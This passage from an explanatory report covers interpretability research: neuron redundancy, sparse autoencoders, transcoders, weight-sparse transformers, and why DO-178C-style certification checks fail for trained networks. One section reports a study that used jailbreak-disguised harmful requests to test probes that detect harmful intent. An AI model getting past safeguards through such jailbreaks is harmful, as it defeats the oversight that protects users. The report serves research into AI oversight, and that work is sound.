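Shilov and colleagues also tested every subset of the six "an" neurons on 100 prompts, ablating the rest of the six layers except for the always-on neurons. The table shows some of the results, with each neuron labelled by its layer and number.

| Group neurons left working | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
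| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| L5:3846 and L12:14182 | About 0.2 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| L14:11888 alone | 0.68 |
| All except L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron L14:11888 recovers most of the behaviour by itself, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues compare this to a vote in which the neurons push towards the same outcome with unequal strength, and there are more votes than necessary to reach it.

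As a simplified example, suppose the model has only two options, a word that starts with a vowel and one that starts with a consonant. Six identical neurons each add 2 points to the vowel word, which would trail by 4 without them, so with all six working it leads by 8. A lead of *g* gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), which here is 99.97%. Removing one neuron cuts the lead to 6 and the probability to 99.8%. Removing four leaves the options level at 50%. Every neuron contributes the same 2 points, but the first one removed appears to have almost no effect because the vowel word is so far ahead.

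This limits what researchers can conclude from ablating one neuron. If the output hardly changes, the neuron may do little, or other neurons may compensate for its loss. Measuring the change in a token's score would often reveal a contribution that is hidden in the change in its probability. The same problem affects the simulation test that Tigges and colleagues used, which scores a description by how much of the damage from ablating a neuron it can repair. If a neuron has good substitutes, ablating it does very little damage, so a high score would show that the description predicts the neuron's activations, but not that the model depends on them.

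Claims about a neuron's role should therefore distinguish what the neuron promotes from what the model needs it for. A neuron may promote vowel words after "an" even if the model never needs it, and the model does not rely on any one of these six neurons to follow "an" correctly. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, though each has a recognisable connection with that fact.

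A developer who disables a neuron linked to dangerous advice might find that the model still gives it. An assessor who tests neurons one at a time could also miss an important group, and testing combinations soon becomes impractical. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion possible pairs of MLP neurons, and disabling even the most damaging pair in the "an" group left the prediction mostly intact.

Other groups of neurons have no such redundancy. In one group that copies text from the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. An assessor can't tell whether a group is redundant without testing it.

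### Larger models use more neurons per token

Small groups of neurons may explain particular behaviours, but an ordinary prediction involves far more. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a prediction needs in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each token, they kept the neurons with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. They allowed the model's loss to rise by 2.9%, the increase Tigges and colleagues reported after removing 92.2% of the expert activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

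In every family of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
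| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

People can easily quote only the trend that suits them. The falling share suggests that neurons in larger models are more specialised, but the rising number means a person has more neurons to follow for each token the model writes. A reviewer could reuse the same descriptions from one token to the next, but would still have to work out how 286,000 neurons combined to produce a single prediction.

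The Goodfire result looks less dramatic when measured the same way. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the proportion that Tigges and colleagues kept from 7.8% to about 18%. That is more than necessary, because some of the shared expert's neurons are dispensable. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same limit.

These numbers probably overestimate how many neurons matter, because a strong activation is a poor guide to influence. When Shilov and colleagues chose neurons by activation strength alone, the resulting groups covered only 2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups did. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* similarly reports that activity in Gemma-2-2B is widely spread but small sets of neurons have decisive effects. If inneratom-ai had chosen neurons by their influence on each prediction, the models might have needed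 far fewer.

The fixed limit also affects the comparison between sizes, because larger models usually start with a lower loss. A 2.9% increase is 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2 and 0.087 for one with a loss of 3. This stricter absolute limit for larger models may account for some of the rise in neurons per token.

### Readable units, misleading connections

Even if every neuron were readable, the connections between them could be hard to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that units communicate through the residual stream, where their directions overlap, so two units can appear to have a strong connection that does nothing useful or even harms the model's predictions. The paper calls these connections interference weights.

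Suppose one neuron promotes "eighties" and a later neuron detects the names of medicines. Their weights might overlap by accident, making it look as if mentions of the 1980s affect how the model handles medicines. If the two neurons never fire together on ordinary text, the connection has no effect there, and training puts little pressure on the model to remove it. Turner and colleagues note that many connections between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens.

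A reviewer can read ordinary software to see when a connection in the code applies, but with a network they would first have to find out which connections the model uses. A connection that stays unused across a large sample of inputs might still become active on an unusual one, so the reviewer couldn't ignore it.

### How other researchers responded to Cammarata

Several researchers doubted from the start that readable neurons would explain much behaviour. MIT Technology Review published reactions to Cammarata's essay in "We were looking at it wrong" (October 2026), which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Calling it a hunch was fair at the time, three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. His other objection has held up better, because Shilov and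 colleagues had to test all 64 subsets of the six "an" neurons to learn how they work together, and nobody could have predicted the results from a description of each neuron.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. His team had already lowered its expectations of ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced the team's move away from them and towards solving practical safety problems directly. Someone with that goal could accept that most neurons are readable and still see no reason to change plans until the descriptions help solve a problem that other methods can't.

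Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Researchers have no agreed way to measure understanding, so his figure is best read as a judgement that they have barely started.

Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. His 90% and Hilton's 0.01% don't necessarily conflict, because Cammarata is estimating what share of neuron poles have one main function, while Hilton is judging how much of the whole mechanism anyone understands. The 10.3% from Shilov and colleagues comes from a much smaller model than the ones Hilton had in mind, but it is the only one of the three figures based on a test of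 whether the neurons account for the model's predictions.

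## Whether learned features are better units than neurons

Many researchers who thought neurons were unreadable hoped to read a network's features instead. If the network stores its features as overlapping directions, a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), might learn those directions and list them for people to read.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a vector of activations *x* from the model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and rebuilds an approximation of *x* from the list. Each number is the activation of one learned feature, and the full set of features is called the dictionary.

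The encoder computes the list. It has one unit per feature, and each unit works like a ReLU neuron with weights *w*ᵢ and an offset *b*ᵢ:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder has a fixed direction *d*ᵢ for every feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds the results to a constant vector *c*:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts both halves together to minimise the loss

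$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the total strength of the active features.

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows why the penalty is necessary. The pair (−0.5, 0.87) is feature 2 alone at strength 1. But the three directions sum to zero, so the same pair is also feature 2 at strength 2 plus features 1 and 3 at strength 1. Both versions rebuild the pair exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first.

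The penalty also distorts the version it favours. If λ is 0.2, a single feature whose true strength is 1 has a loss of (1 − *f*)² + 0.2*f*, which is lowest when *f* is 0.9, so the SAE underestimates the feature's strength by a tenth. A newer design, TopK, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest features on each input.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried an SAE on the one-layer transformer whose neurons their annotator had found so hard to interpret. They trained it on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons, and mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. To see how much of the layer these features captured, they replaced the layer's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the model. This preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. A dictionary of 131,072 features,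 trained with a different penalty, preserved 94.5%.

They also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. It produced many features for single tokens, but most of the others were hard to interpret. This suggests that the interpretable features in the real model came from what the model had learned, and not just from patterns in the text.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

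Some of these features were abstract. One fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in walking directions. It also fired on division by zero. When the team forced it to a high value, Claude reported an error in correct code. When they forced it to a strongly negative value, Claude predicted the output of faulty code as if the fault were not there. Another feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded to descriptions in several languages and to photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text.

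Templeton and colleagues found randomly chosen features significantly easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in the earlier layers correlated above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE was not simply reproducing individual neurons. At the time, these results looked like strong support for learned features as the right unit.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

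An assessor who uses a dictionary of learned features is relying on a second model's approximation of the first. The first model's actual activations equal the reconstruction plus an error that no feature describes. The sparse autoencoders for Claude explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so up to 35% could be unexplained.

The part of the model's activity that a dictionary misses may include things that matter. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude could name every London borough, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. So if a dictionary has no feature for a concept, an assessor can't conclude that the model lacks it. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion features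 in use to have one dedicated to something mentioned once in a billion tokens. They thought that extracting every feature from every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of them while explaining 71% of the variance. Nobody can run this check on a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

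### Dictionaries that disagree

If SAEs recovered the features a model really uses, retraining an SAE should give roughly the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched features between the two dictionaries so that the matches were as close as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other dictionary.

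SAEs shared 42% of their features in the small model Pythia-160M, with a dictionary of about 32,000 features, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000. Training more SAEs increased the overlap only slowly. Among nine trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

Some of the features that appeared only once were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it fired. An assessor who used a different random seed might never have seen it. SAEs trained with the older penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, so some of the instability comes from the design. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which is a problem because enlarging the dictionary is also the usual way to find missing features.

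The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for the same layer of GPT-2. In the larger dictionary, 657 features (43%) had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information.

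Larger dictionaries also merge features that a person would want to keep apart. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as directions at right angles. A small dictionary has a feature for each, and a blue square activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A larger dictionary has room for a single "blue square" feature, which needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.4. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the combined feature even though that feature adds no information. Leask and colleagues found that a feature for Einstein broke down into features including science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. They concluded that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

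That advice is reasonable for a researcher but riskier for a certifier, because the developer could choose the dictionary that makes the model look safest.

### Learned features that match neurons

A transcoder is a related kind of dictionary that reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so researchers can use it in place of the layer when they trace circuits. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski compared the features of 13 transcoders with the neurons in the corresponding layers. Many features were near copies of single neurons, with similar weights and similar activations. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these copies accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

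This is consistent with the low correlations that Templeton and colleagues reported. Their SAEs read the residual stream, which mixes the outputs of many layers, while a transcoder approximates a single layer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also repeated the test with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted how many features had a close match in a second dictionary, and how many of those were copies of neurons.

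| Dictionary size | Features found again | Share of dictionary | Copies of neurons among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 10,500 |

The layer has 20,480 neuron poles. A dictionary about 50 times that size produced only slightly more than 20,480 reproducible features, and nearly half of them were copies of neurons. Many of the others had moved surprisingly little from their random starting weights during training. These results all come from TopK transcoders, but another design had a substantial number of reproducible features that matched no neuron. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

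Transcoders rebuilt the layer's output more accurately than a selection of its strongest neurons did. But after the researchers trained a simple linear correction for the neurons, the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original than the transcoders did. Some of what a transcoder reproduces must therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

Learned features still did better in some cases. When the researchers looked for a unit for a particular two-word phrase, the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on that phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Gemma had no neuron for "red" in the layer they studied. When it translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons were active, each with several meanings, and transcoder features isolated the colour by combining a few neurons at a time. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as learned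 features at their strongest activations, but harder to interpret when weaker activations were included. This helps explain why earlier comparisons, which included weak activations, favoured learned features so heavily.

### A simple probe did better

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical safety task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's activations using weights learned from labelled examples.

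The researchers collected harmful and harmless requests to Gemma 2 9B and disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also made some requests innocuous by wrapping them in other instructions, such as one to count the words in the text. The final test used different datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The team scored each method by how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe did so more than 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar test. No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar test. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

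Some of the information was lost in the SAE's reconstruction. When a probe was trained on the reconstruction instead of the real activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar test with the original SAE. On that test it put roughly one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with at most about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. An assessor who checked the reconstruction only on familiar requests would have missed most of this loss.

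The result may mean that the SAE failed to learn the relevant concepts, or that "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of concepts. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which, but their team made SAE research a lower priority because they and other groups had found enough similar failures. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion from 113 classification tasks. In a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising SAE results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared when compared with a strong enough alternative.

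Kenny Peng and colleagues replied later in 2025 with *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. Their point is fair, because somebody has to decide what a probe should detect and collect examples of it, which is impossible for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

Smith and colleagues used an SAE to look for features that separated harmful from harmless requests, and found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They corrected the data before the main comparison, so the SAE had helped improve the probe that outperformed it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also catch such faults.

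### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to interpret from the start. Bricken and colleagues tried forcing most activations to zero, but gave up because neurons still acquired several meanings. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had very few input and output connections.

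For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit with only nine connections determines whether quoted text closes with a single or double quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron fires on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. A reviewer could check this circuit much as they would check code.

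The researchers found a fault by reading another circuit. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the preceding text. Two brackets would give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A certifier wants inspection to predict failures like this on inputs that nobody has tested yet.

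Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Explaining each circuit by hand took about a day, and some units in the more complex circuits still had several roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

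This drawback might be acceptable for a small network with one narrow job. For large existing models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside the original and learning to translate between their activations. Early results are encouraging, but an assessor would again be examining a second model instead of the one in use.

### What a certifier gains and loses

Neurons are part of the system under assessment, so everyone with access to the weights sees the same ones, and disabling one changes the system itself. Better tests can expose a wrong description of a neuron. A learned feature can be misdescribed too, but even if its description fits it perfectly, the model may use nothing like it.

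A developer who relies on a learned feature should therefore show that it reappears with other seeds and dictionary sizes, and that changing it affects the original model as predicted. The developer should also report the reconstruction error on the inputs that matter, including unusual ones, and compare the feature with a linear probe and with neurons. Arora and colleagues recommend the comparison with neurons for new dictionary methods. The developer needs to fix the training settings in advance, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the starting weights, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the decoder's scaling among the things that affect the result.

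Rejecting learned features altogether would have drawbacks too. Some concepts, like "red" in that layer of Gemma, have no dedicated neuron. The residual stream has no neurons, so reading it takes a probe, a dictionary or some other learned tool.

An assessor can avoid much of the validation by using a dictionary only to find leads and then checking them on the original system. Smith and colleagues noticed the fault in their data through the question-mark feature, but they could confirm it by looking at the requests themselves, so it no longer mattered whether the model really used the feature.

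## The case that a network nobody can read should not be certified for critical use

The strictest position on certification is that a network nobody can read should not be used for critical functions, however well it performs in tests. Aviation provides the best case for this view because its software standard, DO-178C, specifies what reviewers must be able to check. Reviewers cannot perform most of these checks on a trained network, and the substitutes researchers have proposed so far are not equivalent.

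### What DO-178C asks for

Developers start with high-level requirements, such as the earlier one that a warning must sound whenever an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. They refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. For the warning, these might specify which altitude sensor the program reads, how often, and what happens at exactly 500 feet.

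Developers also record links, known as traces, between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A trace can be as simple as a comment above a function giving the requirement's number. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) explains why the links should run in both directions. Somebody probably forgot to implement a requirement that has no code, and code that has no requirement may be unnecessary or do something nobody wanted.

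Reviewers check each product against the one before it, comparing low-level requirements with high-level ones and code with low-level requirements. The assurance level determines how many objectives there are and how many of them must be checked by someone other than the author.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing an independent checker | Low-level requirements | Structural coverage |
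|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Yes | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Yes | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Yes | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No | None |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No | None |

For neural networks, the important difference is between levels C and D. At level D, developers must still show that the software meets its high-level requirements, but an assessor can largely treat it as a black box.

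### Finding code that nobody asked for

Tests based on requirements can show that software does what it should, but they are poor at showing that it does nothing else. Suppose a programmer adds a line of code that silences the landing-gear warning during maintenance, then forgets to remove it. The software still passes every test, because no requirement covers that line and so no test checks it.

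Structural coverage analysis can expose the forgotten line. A tool records which parts of the code the requirements-based tests execute. It shows that the line never ran, and the developers have to find out why. The cause may be a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, warn against just writing a test that runs the line, because people who write tests from the code tend to accept whatever the code does as correct. Any new test has to come from a requirement.

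Executing a line once doesn't test its logic thoroughly, so the higher levels demand more. Level A software needs modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false statement, such as "below 500 feet", and a decision combines conditions, as in "below 500 feet and gear up". Under MC/DC, every condition and every decision must come out both true and false during testing. The tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. Three tests are enough for this decision:

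| Test | Below 500 feet | Gear up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | On |
| 2 | No | Yes | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | Off |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in altitude, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the gear. Each change switches the warning off, so both conditions affect it. Level B requires only decision coverage, which tests 1 and 2 would satisfy because the warning is on in one and off in the other. A program that ignored the landing gear would pass both.

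Testing every combination would be more thorough, but *n* independent conditions have 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs only *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report that real level A software contains decisions with 36 or more conditions. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, whereas running all 69 billion combinations at 100 per second would take nearly 22 years.

### Why a trained network fails these checks

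The first problem is writing the low-level requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that if engineers could break down a task like recognising pedestrians into steps precise enough to program, they wouldn't need a network. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make a pedestrian, and *RBT4DNN* (2025) identifies image inputs as an obstacle to formal specifications in general. Developers collect labelled examples instead, so the data "invisibly" contains the requirements, as Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues put it in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. A reviewer can look through the examples, but they don't specify what the network should do with an image unlike any of them.

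The difficulty in tracing a network's weights is that, without low-level requirements, nobody can name the requirement that a given weight serves. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) overstates the problem when it calls it impossible to trace the impact of a single parameter on the output. Anyone who has the weights can change one and measure what happens on a given input.

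Reading the weights directly has also had little success, even with AI help. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes sessions in which a language model tried to interpret the weights of small image classifiers. In one session, it mistook a classifier of satellite images for a classifier of animals and labelled the output for trees "frog". The model reported that it usually read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle, and that in another session it traced evidence through just seven of the 77 channels in a layer. The researchers never asked it to calculate a network's output step by step, so a more demanding procedure might produce better reviews. The reviews it did produce are far from the complete review that DO-178C expects.

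Structural coverage is too easy for a network to pass, because the code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and every input goes through the same steps. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite the 2017 paper on DeepXplore, a tool for testing networks, in which a single randomly chosen input was enough for 100% code coverage.

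A network could learn to suppress the landing-gear warning in some rare combination of circumstances. This would be as dangerous as the forgotten maintenance line, but the weights responsible are used for every input, so a coverage tool would count the code that uses them as fully tested.

If developers classify the weights as configuration data, they must still verify all the behaviour that results from them. DO-178C allows separate data files that change how a program behaves, but only on that condition. Dmitriev and colleagues consider such verification practical for a small, simple set of parameters and impossible for a large network.

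These objections apply to trained networks, but not necessarily to every network. *Spec2Weights* (2026), for example, describes small networks that a language model writes from a specification. Each network has a certificate that gives the inputs on which it is exact.

### Substitutes for traces and coverage

Aravantinos and Diehl considered tracing each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but rejected the idea because nobody at the time could interpret the role of a single neuron. They proposed tracing the engineers' decisions instead. The engineers would divide the system's operating conditions into categories, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and link every training image to a category. They would also link each version of the network to the previous one, with a score to show that the new version was better.

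Sorting the images this way could reveal gaps in the data. But as an anonymous reviewer of the paper objected, it gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. Comparing versions explains why the engineers preferred this network to the last one they tried, but not what the network does. Aravantinos and Diehl also admit that a developer could present the final version as a lucky first attempt and hide the earlier ones.

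Their claim about neurons now looks too strong, because Tigges and colleagues could predict strong firings well from short descriptions. But a trace has to explain why a neuron is there, and a description of what the neuron does doesn't explain that.

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping records of the data, the starting weights, and the code for training and running the network. If the training process is deterministic, an assessor could repeat it and check that it produces the same weights. This would rule out some kinds of tampering and confusion between versions, but it would not help the assessor understand the network.

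DeepXplore introduced a substitute for structural coverage, called neuron coverage. It counts a neuron as covered if at least one test pushes its activation above a threshold *t*:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons with an activation above } t \text{ on at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

Neuron coverage testing treats neurons like lines of code, but a neuron can fire for more than one reason. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, so it could count as covered after a single picture of a cat. Even if every neuron had only one role, the tests might miss the combination of neurons that causes a failure.

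Researchers soon questioned neuron coverage. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in a paper's title whether it is a meaningful measure for testing deep networks, and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) includes their paper. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites preliminary experiments in which coverage measures did not correlate significantly with a network's performance or with its robustness to adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool it).

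The same paper argues that better coverage measures wouldn't solve the problem. High coverage implies that the tests include many of the features the network learned in training, but the tests may have the same gaps as the training data. If the training images included no snow, the network may have no neurons for snow, and the tests could cover every neuron without including a snowy image. In conventional software, structural coverage can't detect missing code either, but tracing requirements to code would show that no code implements a requirement about snow.

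A leading successor, Neural Coverage (NLC), dropped the threshold in 2023 and measured how widely neurons' activations vary, individually and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, show that adding tests can lower this measure. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its activations. Two tests with activations of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more, with activations of 5 and −5, reduces it to

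$$\frac{100 + 100 + 25 + 25}{4} = 62.5$$

although the larger set includes everything in the smaller one. The inventors of NLC suggested counting new tests only when they raise the score, but then the order matters. If the weaker pair comes first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5. If the stronger pair comes first, the weaker pair is left out and the score stays at 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when they have tested enough.

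### Where the strict view would allow networks

EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European aviation regulator, lets developers seek approval by means other than DO-178C if these keep software just as safe. The strict view is therefore that nobody has found such an alternative for networks they can't read.

More testing can't provide enough evidence for the most critical systems. Regulators want catastrophic failures in large aircraft to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Certifiers don't demand that much testing of ordinary software, but they do expect evidence from requirements, reviews and coverage, which developers can't supply for a trained network.

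People who hold this view can still accept networks where a failure would do little harm. To see where the boundary falls, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, designed a hypothetical system that recognises airport signs through a camera on the aircraft. They considered three uses for the same network:

- **Level D:** the system reads signs aloud to a pilot, who can also see them.
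- **Level C:** the system brakes if the pilot ignores a warning about a sign such as "do not enter", though the pilot can override it.
- **Level A or B:** an aircraft without a pilot uses the signs to find its way along the taxiways.

The team trained a prototype and concluded that it could meet all the level D objectives. Colleagues reviewed the requirements and the training images, and the team tested the network on flight simulator images and about 50 real ones. It detected more than 99% of the signs correctly, against a requirement of 95%. None of this required anyone to understand the network's weights. For level C and above, the team could only list possible ways to fill the gaps, such as neuron coverage.

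The testing was a demonstration, not a full campaign. Even a perfect score on 50 real images would be consistent with a true error rate of almost 6%. The level D rating also depends on pilots continuing to look at the signs. If they came to rely on the voice, a misread sign could do more harm than the rating implies. Anyone who restricts networks to advisory roles therefore has to check that people still treat the output as advice.

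Schweiger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI in aircraft. The applications they considered ready included those whose failure has no effect on safety, those that developers can test on every input, and those that developers can back up with conventional software.

Rules for road vehicles support the same conclusion. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, grades hazards from A, the lowest, to D. It highly recommends that developers walk colleagues through the code at grade A, carry out more formal inspections at grades B to D, and also use MC/DC test coverage at grade D. Developers may use another method if they can justify it. But Aravantinos and Diehl wrote in 2018 that practitioners could not use machine learning for the most critical functions under either the aviation or the automotive standard.

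### Reviewers miss faults in ordinary code too

An opponent can reply that readable software also contains faults that reviewers and testers fail to find. Even MC/DC has blind spots. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, give the example of a programmer who should write "A and (B or C)" but puts the brackets in the wrong place. These four tests satisfy MC/DC for both versions:

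| A | B | C | Correct: A and (B or C) | Faulty: (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True | True |
| True | False | False | False | False |
| True | False | True | True | True |
| False | True | False | False | False |

The versions differ only when A is false and C is true, a combination none of the tests includes. If A stood for "the aircraft is on the ground" and the decision controlled the thrust reversers, the faulty version could deploy them in flight.

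Reviews have also missed serious faults in practice, even in code that engineers could read in full. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch because its guidance software tried to convert a number to a format too small to hold it. The code came from Ariane 4, and this part of it served no purpose on the new rocket after lift-off.

This much scrutiny is expensive too. Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which 74% of respondents called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. They also cite Dupuy and Leveson's case study of satellite software, in which the extra tests needed for MC/DC exposed important errors that functional testing had missed. One case study can't establish how much safety MC/DC adds in general, but it suggests that examining a program's structure finds faults that testing from the outside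 does not.

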